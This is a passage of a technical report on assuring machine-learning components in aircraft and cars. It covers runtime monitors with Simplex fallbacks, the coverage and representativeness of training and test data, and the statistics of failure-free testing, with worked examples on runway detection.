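- Intent: the written definition of what the product should do correctly and completely captures what its stakeholders want, including what safety and the regulations demand.
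- Correctness: the product does what the definition requires in foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Paul and colleagues turn each property into a claim with premises that need evidence. For Intent, the requirements must be correct, complete and verifiable, and the training data must suit the foreseeable conditions. For Correctness, the network must meet its requirements both after training and on the target computer, as judged with data its developers have not used.

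Innocuity is harder to show, because nobody can identify the parts of a neural network that no requirement calls for. Paul and colleagues therefore search for failures instead of unneeded parts. They conclude that no part of the component can have an unacceptable impact if the safety assessment identifies every failure condition and a requirement on the component or on downstream equipment mitigates each one.

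That conclusion depends on how complete the list of failures is. Paul and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive and that the completeness of such a list is "hard to mathematically prove" for systems working in the real world. The three properties do not make up for a missed hazard, because Holloway places the safety assessment outside them and defines an unacceptable impact as one that compromises the assessment. A hazard that the assessment missed may therefore never count against the product. He also says that the three properties are assumed to be sufficient, and that nobody has yet conclusively demonstrated this.

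Another objection is that the properties are too general to use. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) judges them too abstract to serve as a complete means of compliance until someone refines them for a given technology. *From Skepticism to Understanding* lists "too abstract to be practical" among the misconceptions about them. The runway study gives some support to both positions. The properties led its engineers to place a requirement on the flight management system that an analysis of the network alone could have missed. But the properties did not supply any error limits, and Paul and colleagues still ask how to quantify a network's failure probability as engineers do for conventional sensors. They write that "several challenging questions remain to be answered" before they can rigorously validate their arguments.

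### Will the three subsystems disagree?

A perception subsystem usually can't determine whether its own output for a new image is correct. Paul and colleagues therefore use three, so that the flight management system can detect an error by comparing their outputs. The level A case depends on this comparison, which works only if a wrong subsystem's output differs from the others.

Some problems affect only one camera, such as dirt on its lens, and a reflection that confuses the nose camera may look different from the wing. But all three cameras look at the same runway at the same moment, so darkness or worn paint affects them all. Even the network trained only on night images scored 21.6 at night, while the daytime networks scored between 1.2 and 3.3 in the conditions they were trained on. The night images themselves therefore seem to be difficult, and the other two cameras would probably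 have the same trouble. Paul and colleagues also do not call for three different networks, and copies of one network would tend to share its weaknesses.

The data can't answer this question, because they contain no images from the nose or the left wing. Someone would have to record all three cameras together, along with the aircraft's true position, and find every period in which at least one estimate is wrong by more than the tolerance. The argument depends on the share of those periods in which the flight management system fails to detect the error, calculated separately for each condition.

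As worded, the fourth requirement may not apply when two subsystems agree and the third is wrong, because the three do not all disagree. No other requirement has the flight management system ignore the third subsystem in that case. The fourth requirement also doesn't define how large a difference counts as disagreement or how long a cycle lasts. At one cycle per second, the rate at which the simulator captured images, an aircraft rolling at 50 knots would travel about 260 metres before the announcement.

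A prompt announcement only turns misleading data into a loss of data, which is also rated catastrophic in the failure table. A pilot might take over at that point, but in the version without a pilot, none of the four requirements provides another way to steer.

### Hazards without a malfunction

Denney and Pai's taxiing example includes two kinds of accident cause. The controller can malfunction, or the camera may be unable to see the centreline markings because of darkness or worn paint, even though nothing has broken. The car industry addresses these two kinds of cause in separate standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, on the assumption that the intended function is safe. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise because the specification has a gap or the system performs too poorly for the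 situation. ISO calls these causes functional insufficiencies and notes their relevance to machine learning.

An insufficiency may go unnoticed until a particular feature of the scene, the triggering condition, exposes it. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives the example of an automated car passing parked vehicles. The car can't predict the behaviour of a pedestrian it can't see. The specification omits hidden areas that may contain people, and the triggering condition is a pedestrian in one of them. One resulting requirement is that the training data contain labelled hidden areas, but like the data requirement in the runway study, it sets no level of performance. The car also needs a requirement on its behaviour, such as passing slowly enough to stop if someone steps out.

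Ratings based on malfunctions can miss such hazards. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that a perception module may have the lowest ISO 26262 rating, which calls for only ordinary quality management, and still fail to recognise an object when its hardware has no fault. A low rating should therefore not exempt a learned component from the second analysis.

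Under ISO 21448, developers identify hazards, set criteria for the risk that may remain, and look for insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them. If the risk is too high, they can improve the system, restrict its use, hand control to the driver or take steps against misuse. After testing and releasing the system, they monitor it for new problems. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes how the standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The aim is to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown.

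People can also trigger a hazard by misunderstanding a system that works as designed. ISO's examples are a driver who stops paying attention while using a system that needs supervision, and one who believes a function is on when it is off. ISO covers misuse that developers can reasonably foresee, but not deliberate abuse or cyberattacks. By the same reasoning, the runway system's failure table would gain a line for a pilot who believes the autopilot is still steering after it has disengaged.

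Unknown scenarios are the hardest part, because developers can't write a requirement for a scene they haven't imagined. Simulation can help find these scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that turns conditions such as clutter, narrow passages and blocked views into simulated layouts, then flags any layout in which the navigation software breaks a safety limit. Engineers can treat a flagged layout as a known scenario and modify the design. But the search covers only what the layouts can represent, so a hazard that depends on anything else will stay unknown.

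ISO 21448 is least helpful on how to allocate a vehicle's overall risk limit among its components. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) finds that, for cars that drive themselves at least part of the time, the standard suggests translating this limit into performance requirements that developers can verify for each component, but is vague about how. A second edition was still a working draft at ISO in July 2026, so for now developers have to work out the method and justify it themselves.

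## Choosing monitors and fallbacks

A developer can meet a strict limit on harmful errors in two ways. The first, which aviation calls design-time assurance, is to show that the learned component almost never makes them. The second, run-time assurance, is to accept that the component will make some errors and build the rest of the system so that few cause harm. This relies on a runtime monitor, a separate function that checks the component during operation and can hand control to a fallback. The developer still needs to know how often the component fails, because the number of errors that get past the monitor depends on how many the component makes.

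### The Simplex arrangement

Engineers call the usual design Simplex. The name was in use by 1998, for a way to upgrade control software safely while it runs. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied it to a pendulum and a small rover with learned controllers. It works as follows:

1. The complex function, such as a neural network controller, runs the system in normal operation. The safety case does not depend on its being right.
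2. A simpler trusted function stands ready to take over. It may use a classical control method or just bring the vehicle to a halt.
3. The monitor repeatedly compares the state of the system with a boundary that engineers set in advance.
4. When the state reaches the boundary, the switching rule disconnects the complex function and connects the simple one.
5. Once the state is well inside the boundary again, the rule may return control. The threshold for returning should be stricter than the one for leaving, or the system may flip rapidly between the two.

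Setting the boundary is the hard part. If the pendulum, a pole balanced upright on a rotating arm, leans too far before the system switches, the simple controller can't right it. The boundary must lie inside the set of states from which the simple controller can recover, with a margin for the time that detection and switching take. Engineers can calculate this set for a pendulum from its equations of motion. For the rover, Nesti and colleagues instead set limits on speed and distance from obstacles. If the boundary is too cautious, the system switches away from the network when nothing is wrong. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies knowledge of the recoverable region as the main constraint on a good switching rule.

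The fallback does not have to do the network's job, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. It is much easier to prove that a rover will stop than that it will drive well. However, the design fails if no simple action is safe, as when an aircraft has just touched down and can't simply stop steering.

The monitor and fallback also have to keep working when the network's software crashes or responds late. Nesti and colleagues ran the network under an ordinary operating system and put the monitor, the fallback and the control of sensors and motors in a separate, protected part of the same computer.

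Aviation's version of Simplex is ASTM's standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It allows run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe the draft of the standard in their paper *ASTM F3269*. The draft adds an input manager, which validates data before the monitor or fallback uses it.

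The draft's most useful rule is that every point in the component's intended range of operation must be covered by a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the developer has to supply it or prohibit operation there. A German cargo drone project meets the rule with a geofence. If the drone crosses a set boundary, the system terminates the flight before the drone reaches a populated area. Terminating the flight is an acceptable fallback only because the drone flies over empty land. The pilotless version of the runway alignment system that Paul and colleagues analysed would fail the rule, because it has no other way to steer.

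### What each kind of check can catch

A monitor can rarely determine whether the component's output is correct, so it checks something easier. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, explains that if conventional software could work out the correct output for every input, the developer would use that software instead.

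| Check | What it compares | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range check | Outputs or operating conditions with fixed limits | Impossible values; use outside the operating domain | Plausible wrong answers |
| Physical-consistency check | Outputs with known geometry or physics | Answers that contradict one another | Errors that fit together |
| Detector of unfamiliar input | Inputs with the training data | Blurred images, unusual lighting | Errors on ordinary-looking inputs |
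| Diverse redundant channels | Outputs of separately built sensors and models | Errors in one channel | Errors that the channels share |

Range checks are the easiest to verify because they consist of explicit rules. If every value within the limits is safe, capping the output prevents harm whatever the network does. This works for a control setting with a narrow safe range, but not for a runway position, because a position 10 metres off is as plausible as the true one.

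A physical-consistency check can catch some of those plausible errors. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted one that satellite navigation receivers use to detect faulty signals. Their network marks the four corners of the runway in a camera image and states an uncertainty for each mark. Software then finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the marks. The corners supply eight coordinates, but position and orientation take only six numbers, which leaves two for checking. The software calculates where the corners should appear from the fitted position and, in simplified form, adds up

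$$T = \sum_i \left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2,$$

where $r_i$ is the gap between a marked and a calculated coordinate and $\sigma_i$ the stated uncertainty. A large $T$ means that no aircraft position fits the marks well.

To test the check, the team moved the far end of the runway by 184 metres in the network's output for each validation image. The values of $T$ for these altered outputs were clearly separate from the normal ones. This is good evidence that the check detects one large, artificial error, but it can't detect perfectly correlated errors. If the network marked the corners of an identical parallel runway, for example, all four marks would be wrong but consistent with each other. The check can also miss errors if the network's own uncertainties are too large, because $T$ then stays small.

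Detectors of unfamiliar input flag images unlike those in the training set. Because they are trained on the same data as the component, they share many of its assurance problems, and Adelard advises against relying on them heavily. Most also check one input at a time, so gradual drift after approval needs separate monitoring.

Redundant channels help only if they do not share the cause of the error. Two networks of different design can learn the same mistake from the same wrong labels. In the runway alignment system, a satellite position would catch more night-time errors than a fourth camera, because satellite positioning does not depend on light.

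### What a shared weakness costs

Suppose a landing component gives a dangerous output once in 1,000 landings and a monitor misses 1 percent of those errors. If the misses are independent of what caused the error, one landing in 100,000 has an undetected error. Now suppose that a tenth of the errors come from conditions that also blind the monitor, such as glare. With $e$ for the error rate, $b$ for the share of errors that blind the monitor and $m$ for its miss rate on the rest, the rate of undetected errors is

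$$e\,[\,b + (1-b)\,m\,] = 0.001 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01) = 0.000109,$$

or about one in 9,200. The shared weakness makes the result nearly eleven times worse. Improving the monitor hardly helps, because even if it caught every other error the rate would still be one in 10,000. Halving the shared part would bring it to about one in 17,000. An engineer should therefore look for common causes before tuning the monitor.

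False alarms also matter because each fallback carries some risk, perhaps from a hurried manual takeover. If the monitor wrongly rejects 1 percent of correct landings, 100,000 landings produce 999 needless fallbacks and 89 justified ones, while 11 errors go undetected. With these figures, the monitor makes landings safer only if an average fallback is less than about one twelfth as dangerous as an undetected error.

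The unit of a false alarm rate also matters, because 1 percent per image is much worse than 1 percent per landing. If the rate is 1 percent per image, a landing involves 60 images, and false alarms are independent, 45 percent of faultless landings would have at least one false alarm.

### How monitors perform on runway images

Recently measured miss rates are far from 1 percent. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, 2026) trained a small network to draw a box around the runway, using 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways and counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, drew a false box or placed the box too inaccurately.

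They then added three monitors. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the permitted approach. The second compares brightness, colour saturation and two other properties of the image with the training set. The third examines values inside the network and rejects patterns unlike those that accompanied correct detections in training. The first three columns of figures in the table are percentages of all test images. The last column is the error rate among the images the monitors accepted, calculated from the other figures.

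| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors undetected | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Operating domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Unfamiliar input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Network's internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together the monitors catch almost half of the errors, but they also reject 40.8 percent of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would leave 12.0 percent of images with undetected errors, compared with 10.5 percent for the monitors. Only the monitor of internal values does much better than chance on its own. However, the operating-domain monitor should reject images from outside the permitted approach even when the network is right, so error detection is an incomplete measure of its performance.

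Dario and colleagues also degraded the images with blur, fog, noise and excess brightness. Under strong defocus blur, the unfamiliar-input monitor rejected every image. This was sensible because the network was wrong on 62 percent of them. The monitor also rejected nearly every image with mild noise, although the network was right on 68 percent of those. Under a medium level of another kind of blur, the monitor missed 85 percent of the network's errors.

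The monitor of internal values missed 80 percent of the errors on the original images and 94 percent under the heaviest noise. It shares a weakness with the network, because noise that disrupts the network also disrupts the values the monitor reads. The researchers used simple monitors and a strict definition of error, so better results are possible, but they judge that current monitors reject too many correct outputs for safety-critical use.

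A newer detector looks more promising in its published results. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) split a landing network's internal activity into 512 recurring patterns. They classed a pattern as runway content if it behaved alike across four sources of images, and as visual style otherwise. Their monitor uses 34 of the patterns, mostly content, to judge whether the network has found enough of the runway to be trusted. It scored 0.96 on AUROC, meaning it ranks a random bad case as more suspect than a random good one 96 percent of the time. The test set was artificial, and the score does not give the number of false alarms at a usable threshold, so it can't be compared directly with the table above.

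### When a human supervisor counts as protection

One example for F3269 is a learned autopilot with two fallbacks: an automatic recovery function and a pilot who can disengage the autopilot or take the controls. A supervising pilot is both a monitor and a fallback, and the developer has to ask the same questions about misses, delays and shared weaknesses.

The first difficulty is that operators may not stay attentive. Adelard warns that operators who have seen a system handle easy cases may trust it in hard ones, and may come to ignore a sensor that raises many false alarms. In the landing example, 92 percent of the monitor's alarms would be needless. Developers may also introduce a learned component so they can employ less skilled staff, who are less able to notice its mistakes.

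A human can be too slow to serve as the fallback. An aircraft rolling at 50 knots with its nose 4 degrees off the centreline moves sideways at about 1.8 metres a second. If the pilot takes five seconds to notice and respond, the aircraft will have drifted about 9 metres.

The supervisor may also fail in the same conditions as the component. SMIRK's hazard analysis relies on the driver to brake when the system misses a pedestrian, but automatic emergency braking is most needed when the driver has not seen the pedestrian either.

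The safety case should credit a human supervisor only if they can detect the component's errors from information that does not come from the component, and have the time and skill to correct them. The evidence should come from trials in which people watch the system work normally for long periods before an unannounced failure. The developer should report how many failures the participants missed and how long the slowest responses took, because an average response time does not show the cases that end in an accident.

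### When the component can have a lower assurance level

Run-time assurance shifts the most rigorous work to simpler parts. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor, switch and fallback must meet the assurance level required for the function they protect. If the function requires level A, all three must meet level A, while the complex function can have a lower level or none. The case for this approach is strong for the cargo drone's geofence, because the monitor only compares the drone's position with a boundary and the fallback is safe wherever the drone may fly.

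The case is weak when the monitor is also a trained model. A learned detector monitoring a level A function would need level A assurance, which EASA has ruled out for now, so the developer would have two unassured networks instead of one.

Regulators have so far refused to lower the component's level automatically when a design includes a monitor. A block diagram can't show how many errors the monitor misses or which conditions make both the monitor and the component fail, and the measurements on runway images give little reason to assume that such errors or conditions are few. An industry project at the aerospace research cooperative AVSI (2020) asked under what conditions Simplex cannot work for machine learning, and the question is still open. In June 2026, the FAA published *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which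 examined run-time assurance and called for new standards specific to AI and more research on real-time monitoring.

For now, an applicant who wants a lower level has to argue for it case by case. The most useful evidence would be tests that run the component and the monitor on the same inputs, across the whole operating domain, so that the regulator can count the component errors that the monitor misses.

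## Showing that the data and training suit the operating domain

To count a component's errors across its operating domain, a developer needs test data that cover the whole domain. Training data must cover it too, because a network trained without examples of wet runways at night may make errors on them. Showing that both sets of data are adequate is called learning assurance. EASA's *Concept Paper* defines it much as the FAA defines development assurance, but applies the definition to errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise well enough and withstand adverse conditions.

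The 2024 paper is guidance and has no legal force. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a successor for comment that adds techniques including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A blog post on the successor's opening chapters, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that the new document keeps learning assurance and the W-shaped process behind it.

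### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw development as a V. Requirements and design run down the left side, and tests run up the right, each checking the requirements at its own level. A learned component needs a second V, which makes the diagram a W, because developers produce the model twice, first by training it and then by turning it into software for the aircraft's computer. EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021) traces the W to a 2020 project with the company Daedalean.

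| Step | What the developer does | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Defines the domain's parameters and the qualities the data must have | Learning assurance plan; component and data requirements; review results |
| Data management | Collects, labels, cleans and divides the data | Sources; every operation on the data; three datasets; results of checks |
| Learning management | Chooses the kind of model, the training method and the pass levels | Model architecture; training requirements; expected scores |
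| Training | Sets the weights and compares candidates | Training curves; scores on validation data |
| Checking the trained model | Tests it on unseen data, with noise and in adverse conditions | Test results; description of the final model |
| Implementation | Converts the model for the target computer | Each conversion, with evidence that behaviour stayed the same |
| Checking on the target hardware | Repeats the tests there | Results; explanation of any difference |
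| Independent check of data and learning | Confirms that the test data cover the domain | Evidence of coverage |

The pass levels are set before training, so an assessor should compare their dates with the training dates. Meeting a pass level that someone set after seeing the test results is weak evidence.

Developers must also report findings from these steps to the safety engineers. If they discover that a network works only above a certain image brightness, the hazard analysis has to account for this new operating limit. EASA also wants the measured performance sent back to the safety assessment twice, once for the trained model and once for the version on the target hardware.

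During implementation, developers may remove anything needed only for training and change the file format or the arithmetic, as long as outputs stay within stated tolerances. If deleting weights or storing them less precisely changes the model's behaviour, the developer has to return to the learning steps. EASA says that existing hardware guidance does not account for some properties of graphics processors, such as timing that can vary from run to run.

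### From a description to a grid

A phrase such as "daylight approaches in good weather" must be turned into parameters with ranges before it can be checked against a dataset. EASA starts from the conditions in which the whole system operates and refines them for the component, adding parameters that matter only to its sensors, such as contrast or blur from vibration. If the network performs well enough in only part of the system's ranges, the component's ranges may be narrower. One range may also depend on another. For example, the sun is low only at certain times of day. Specialists then review the list of parameters, including those with no natural scale, such as weather.

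The next step is to divide each range into bands. Every combination of bands is a cell, and a dataset is complete if it has enough examples in each cell that matters. For the airport sign reader, three airports, four kinds of weather and six one-metre bands of distance make 72 cells. Adding four times of day, three camera heights and three sideways offsets (these three numbers are invented) raises the total to 2,592. The study's 552 images could fill at most 21 percent of those cells.

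Ten parameters with five bands each give

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

cells. A camera taking one image a second would need 113 days to put one image in each, even if no two images fell in the same cell.

A weaker test requires only that every pair of bands from two different parameters occur together in at least one image. Ten parameters with five bands each form 45 pairs of parameters, and each pair has 25 combinations of bands, so there are 1,125 combinations to cover. Each image covers 45 of them. A dataset can pass this test with far fewer images than it would need to cover every combination of all ten parameters, but it may not include any image that combines night, rain and glare.

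Neither test can reveal a parameter that nobody listed. *What Did I Learn? (2025)* describes two measures from road vehicle testing that help with this problem. The first is the share of the operating domain that recorded driving covers. The second is the share of recorded driving that fits the developer's catalogue of scenarios. If the second share is low, the catalogue is missing situations that occur in the real world.

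### Shrinking the grid

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a way to make the grid small enough to fill:

1. Merge related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation.
2. Work out which parameters depend on one another, and whether physics determines the relationship or someone has to estimate it from data.
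3. Remove combinations that are impossible or can't lead to harm.
4. Divide the remaining ranges into bands, with finer bands where safety is more sensitive.
5. Find the cells without test data, write scenarios for them and repeat the check.

They tried it on VerticalCAS, an experimental collision avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The system has few parameters, so they skipped the first step, and they used equal bands throughout.

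| Stage | Cells |
|---|---|
| All five variables (100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 bands) | 55,296,000 |
| After fixing the intruder's vertical speed and the previous advice | 192,000 |
| After removing combinations judged impossible or harmless | 76,416 |
| Of these, cells with test data | 2,001 |

One filter comes from physics. The aircraft can change height by at most 3,200 feet a minute, or 53.3 feet a second, and a vertical gap of 100 feet counts as a near collision. With $\tau$ seconds left before the aircraft are closest, an intruder therefore matters only if the height difference, in feet, is no more than

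$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min(1500,\; 100 + 53.3\,\tau).$$

At ten seconds the limit is 633 feet. The other filter removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

The file's 1.97 million rows gave 2.6 percent coverage. Earlier experiments had produced those rows for other purposes, so the low figure doesn't count against the method, but it does show that a huge dataset can be very repetitive.

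The reduction itself is more questionable. Fixing two variables cut the number of cells by a factor of 288, while the filters cut it by a factor of 2.5. The intruder flew level in every recorded scenario, so the smaller grid can't support a claim about climbing or descending intruders. The network may also respond differently to the same encounter when the previous advice, which is one of the system's inputs, changes.

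The second filter is also unsafe as it stands. Suppose an aircraft is 200 feet below an intruder and descending, with 30 seconds to go. The physical limit keeps this case because the aircraft could still climb into the intruder's path. The second filter removes it as harmless, but it is harmless only if the network doesn't advise a climb, which is what a test should check. Stefani and colleagues maintain that their reduction discards no safety-relevant combination, but they acknowledge that one example in a cell shows only that someone tested there, and that the model may still behave wrongly.

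### Are the proportions right?

A dataset can have examples in every cell and still give a misleading error rate if far too many of them are easy. It is representative if its examples occur in the proportions expected in service. To check this, the developer first needs a target distribution for each parameter. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends taking it from real operations if possible, then from simulation, then from a physical argument, with expert judgement as the last resort.

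EASA suggests standard statistical tests for the comparison, including the chi-squared test, which becomes too sensitive as datasets grow. Suppose the target is half day and half night, and 50.2 percent of the images were taken by day. The test statistic is 0.016 for 1,000 images and 16 for a million. The usual limit is 3.84, so the larger dataset fails the test over a difference that hardly matters.

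Stefani and colleagues therefore measure the size of the mismatch in two other ways. If $P_i$ is the target share for band $i$, $Q_i$ the share in the data and $n$ the number of examples, the measures are

$$D = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}, \qquad V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{(Q_i - P_i)^2}{P_i}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D$, and a form of Cramér's V, $V$, are both zero when the data match the target perfectly. $D$ rises steeply when the data have almost nothing in a range where the target has a lot. $V$ does not grow simply because the dataset is larger. One proposal treats $D$ of 0.5 or more, or $V$ of 0.4 or more, as a failure, though no regulator has set such limits.

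Their height data show why a coverage figure is not enough. About 90 percent of the bands contain data, but most examples lie within 500 feet of the intruder's height, while the target distribution extends 2,800 feet above and below it. $D$ is 1.04, which is a clear failure, yet the published $V$ is 0.17, which they rate as good. The formula could hardly give 0.17 for these data, because a value that low would mean that moving at most about 8 percent of the examples to other bands would reproduce the target. An extra division by the number of bands less one, inside the square root, would explain the figure. Without that division, $V$ would be about 1.7, and the data would fail on both measures.

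The target was an assumed bell curve, not taken from flight records, so even a correct calculation shows only a mismatch with an assumption. Developers may also have good reason to depart from the real proportions. Under AMLAS, verification data should over-represent difficult cases, whereas EASA wants data that follow the right distribution. A developer can satisfy both by measuring the error rate in each condition and weighting it by that condition's share of operations. If half the test images were taken at night, and the error rate is 2 percent at night and 0.1 percent by day, the raw rate is 1.05 percent. If only a tenth of real flights are at night, the weighted rate is 0.29 percent.

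### What MLEAP found

These measures work for quantities such as height and time, but they are not enough for images, because nobody can list every possible background. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP project, describes two years of work by Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis on this and related problems. They tried methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft from photographs, and collision avoidance for drones.

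One method, principal component analysis, reduces each example to two or three numbers and plots them. An empty patch in the plot may indicate missing data. Another method compares examples across datasets to check whether the test set resembles the training set. A third uses entropy, a measure of how varied or unpredictable the content is, to find complex regions that probably need more examples.

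The team obtained useful results for tables of numbers and for images, and dismissed few methods. For speech, however, analysing numerical summaries of the recordings gave no helpful results. More disappointingly, none of the tools measured completeness or representativeness directly. The team had identified more than fifteen factors that influence these properties, and no tool could isolate even some of them. Every method gave "fuzzy" information that needed rigorous expert analysis, and none was sufficient alone.

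An empty patch on a plot may be a gap in the data or a combination of values that can't occur, and the plot doesn't show which. A safety case should therefore present several methods together with the expert's reasoning, so that an assessor can dispute it. MLEAP recommends starting with the operating domain to determine what data to collect, then using the trained model's errors to find what is still missing.

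### Keeping three datasets apart

EASA divides the data into the same three sets as AMLAS but names two of them differently. EASA's validation data, which developers use to choose between candidate models and settings, correspond to AMLAS's internal test data, and EASA's test data correspond to AMLAS's verification data. An assessor should therefore check how the developers used each set rather than rely on its name.

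Leakage occurs when information from the test set influences development, so the test score overstates the model's performance. For safety-related uses, EASA says the test set should share no data points with the training and validation sets. That rule alone is too weak for video, because two frames a second apart are different data points but nearly the same picture. Dividing the data by flight, runway or person is safer. Dario and colleagues divided theirs by runway, testing their runway detector only on runways absent from its training data.

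Repeated testing also leaks information. A team that sees its model fail in fog, adds foggy images to the training data and retests on the same test set has used that set to guide training. EASA warns that retesting this way may invalidate the set and require a new one, so prudent developers hold some data in reserve.

Label errors in training data cause the model to learn the wrong behaviour, and those in test data distort its measured error rate. If one test label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect component will appear to make one error in 1,000, which is ten times a limit of one in 10,000. If the model has learned the same mistake as the labellers, its wrong answer will be marked as right. A second team can estimate the rate of label errors by labelling a random sample without seeing the first team's labels. Cleaning the data also adds errors, for example when someone deletes data from a rare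 but genuine condition as an outlier.

Synthetic data can fill cells that are too rare or dangerous to record. EASA accepts synthetic data as a supplement but prefers test sets to come from real operations. It makes an exception for models that imitate an existing high-fidelity model, whose outputs can supply all the test data. Altered copies of real images can also enlarge a dataset, but they may show things that never occur in service. For example, flipping a runway image left to right reverses the painted runway number. The most direct check on synthetic images is to recreate some real scenes in the simulator and compare the network's errors on each pair. If the network does markedly better on the simulated versions, its synthetic test score overstates how well it will work in flight.

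## Verifying the trained model by testing, statistics and proof

Once developers have test data that match the operating domain, they can run the finished model on the data and count its errors. Even if it makes none, its failure rate may be above zero, because a longer test might have found an error. The developers therefore have to work out how low a failure rate the result supports.

### What a test without failures supports

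Take a component that fails on each trial with probability $p$, independently of the other trials. It passes $n$ trials in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Developers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below $p$ if a component that bad would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

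The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. The same rule applies to hours of operation.

| Target failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours | One unit running non-stop | 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 9 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 4 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 5 weeks |
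| 1 in a million | 3 million | 342 years | 1 year |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,420 years | 10 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,200 years | 100 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 1,000 years |

For the runway detector that Durand and colleagues analysed, verifying a limit of one failure per ten thousand approaches requires 30,000 test approaches without a failure. If the detector fails once, the required total rises to about 47,000, and if it fails twice, to about 63,000. A detector that only just meets the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing the failure-free test. For a 95 percent chance of passing, a detector needs a true failure rate about 58 times lower than the limit.

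The trials must be independent, but successive camera images are not. If a camera takes one image a second and a landing lasts a minute, 30,000 images come from only 500 landings. In the worst case, the model succeeds or fails on all the images from a landing together, and the test can only support a claim of at most about one failure in 167 landings.

The trials must also follow the operating profile, the mix of conditions that the component will meet in service. For example, tests run only on clear mornings do not support claims about performance on wet nights. The model must stay the same, because a retrained network is a different component and its count of trials starts again at zero.

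### Why longer testing does not reach one in a billion

The classic studies of this limit date from 1993. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

Testers might save time by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

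*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can give confidence that it hasn't. Retraining a network is an extreme case, because it can change every weight.

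Another approach is to run several separately written versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. Suppose three versions run once a second and each fails once in a million executions. If they fail independently, two of them fail together about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that if they don't, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Ordinary testing can't show whether the failures are independent, since a joint failure that occurs once in ten million hours would probably not appear in a century of tests. An earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson, with 27 versions and a million inputs, produced far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. The same objection applies to the three perception subsystems in the GE runway alignment study.

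Testing can demonstrate very low failure rates if a system acts rarely and each test is quick. Butler and Finelli put the testing time at 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input. A flight control system doesn't have this advantage because it reads its inputs ten or more times a second.

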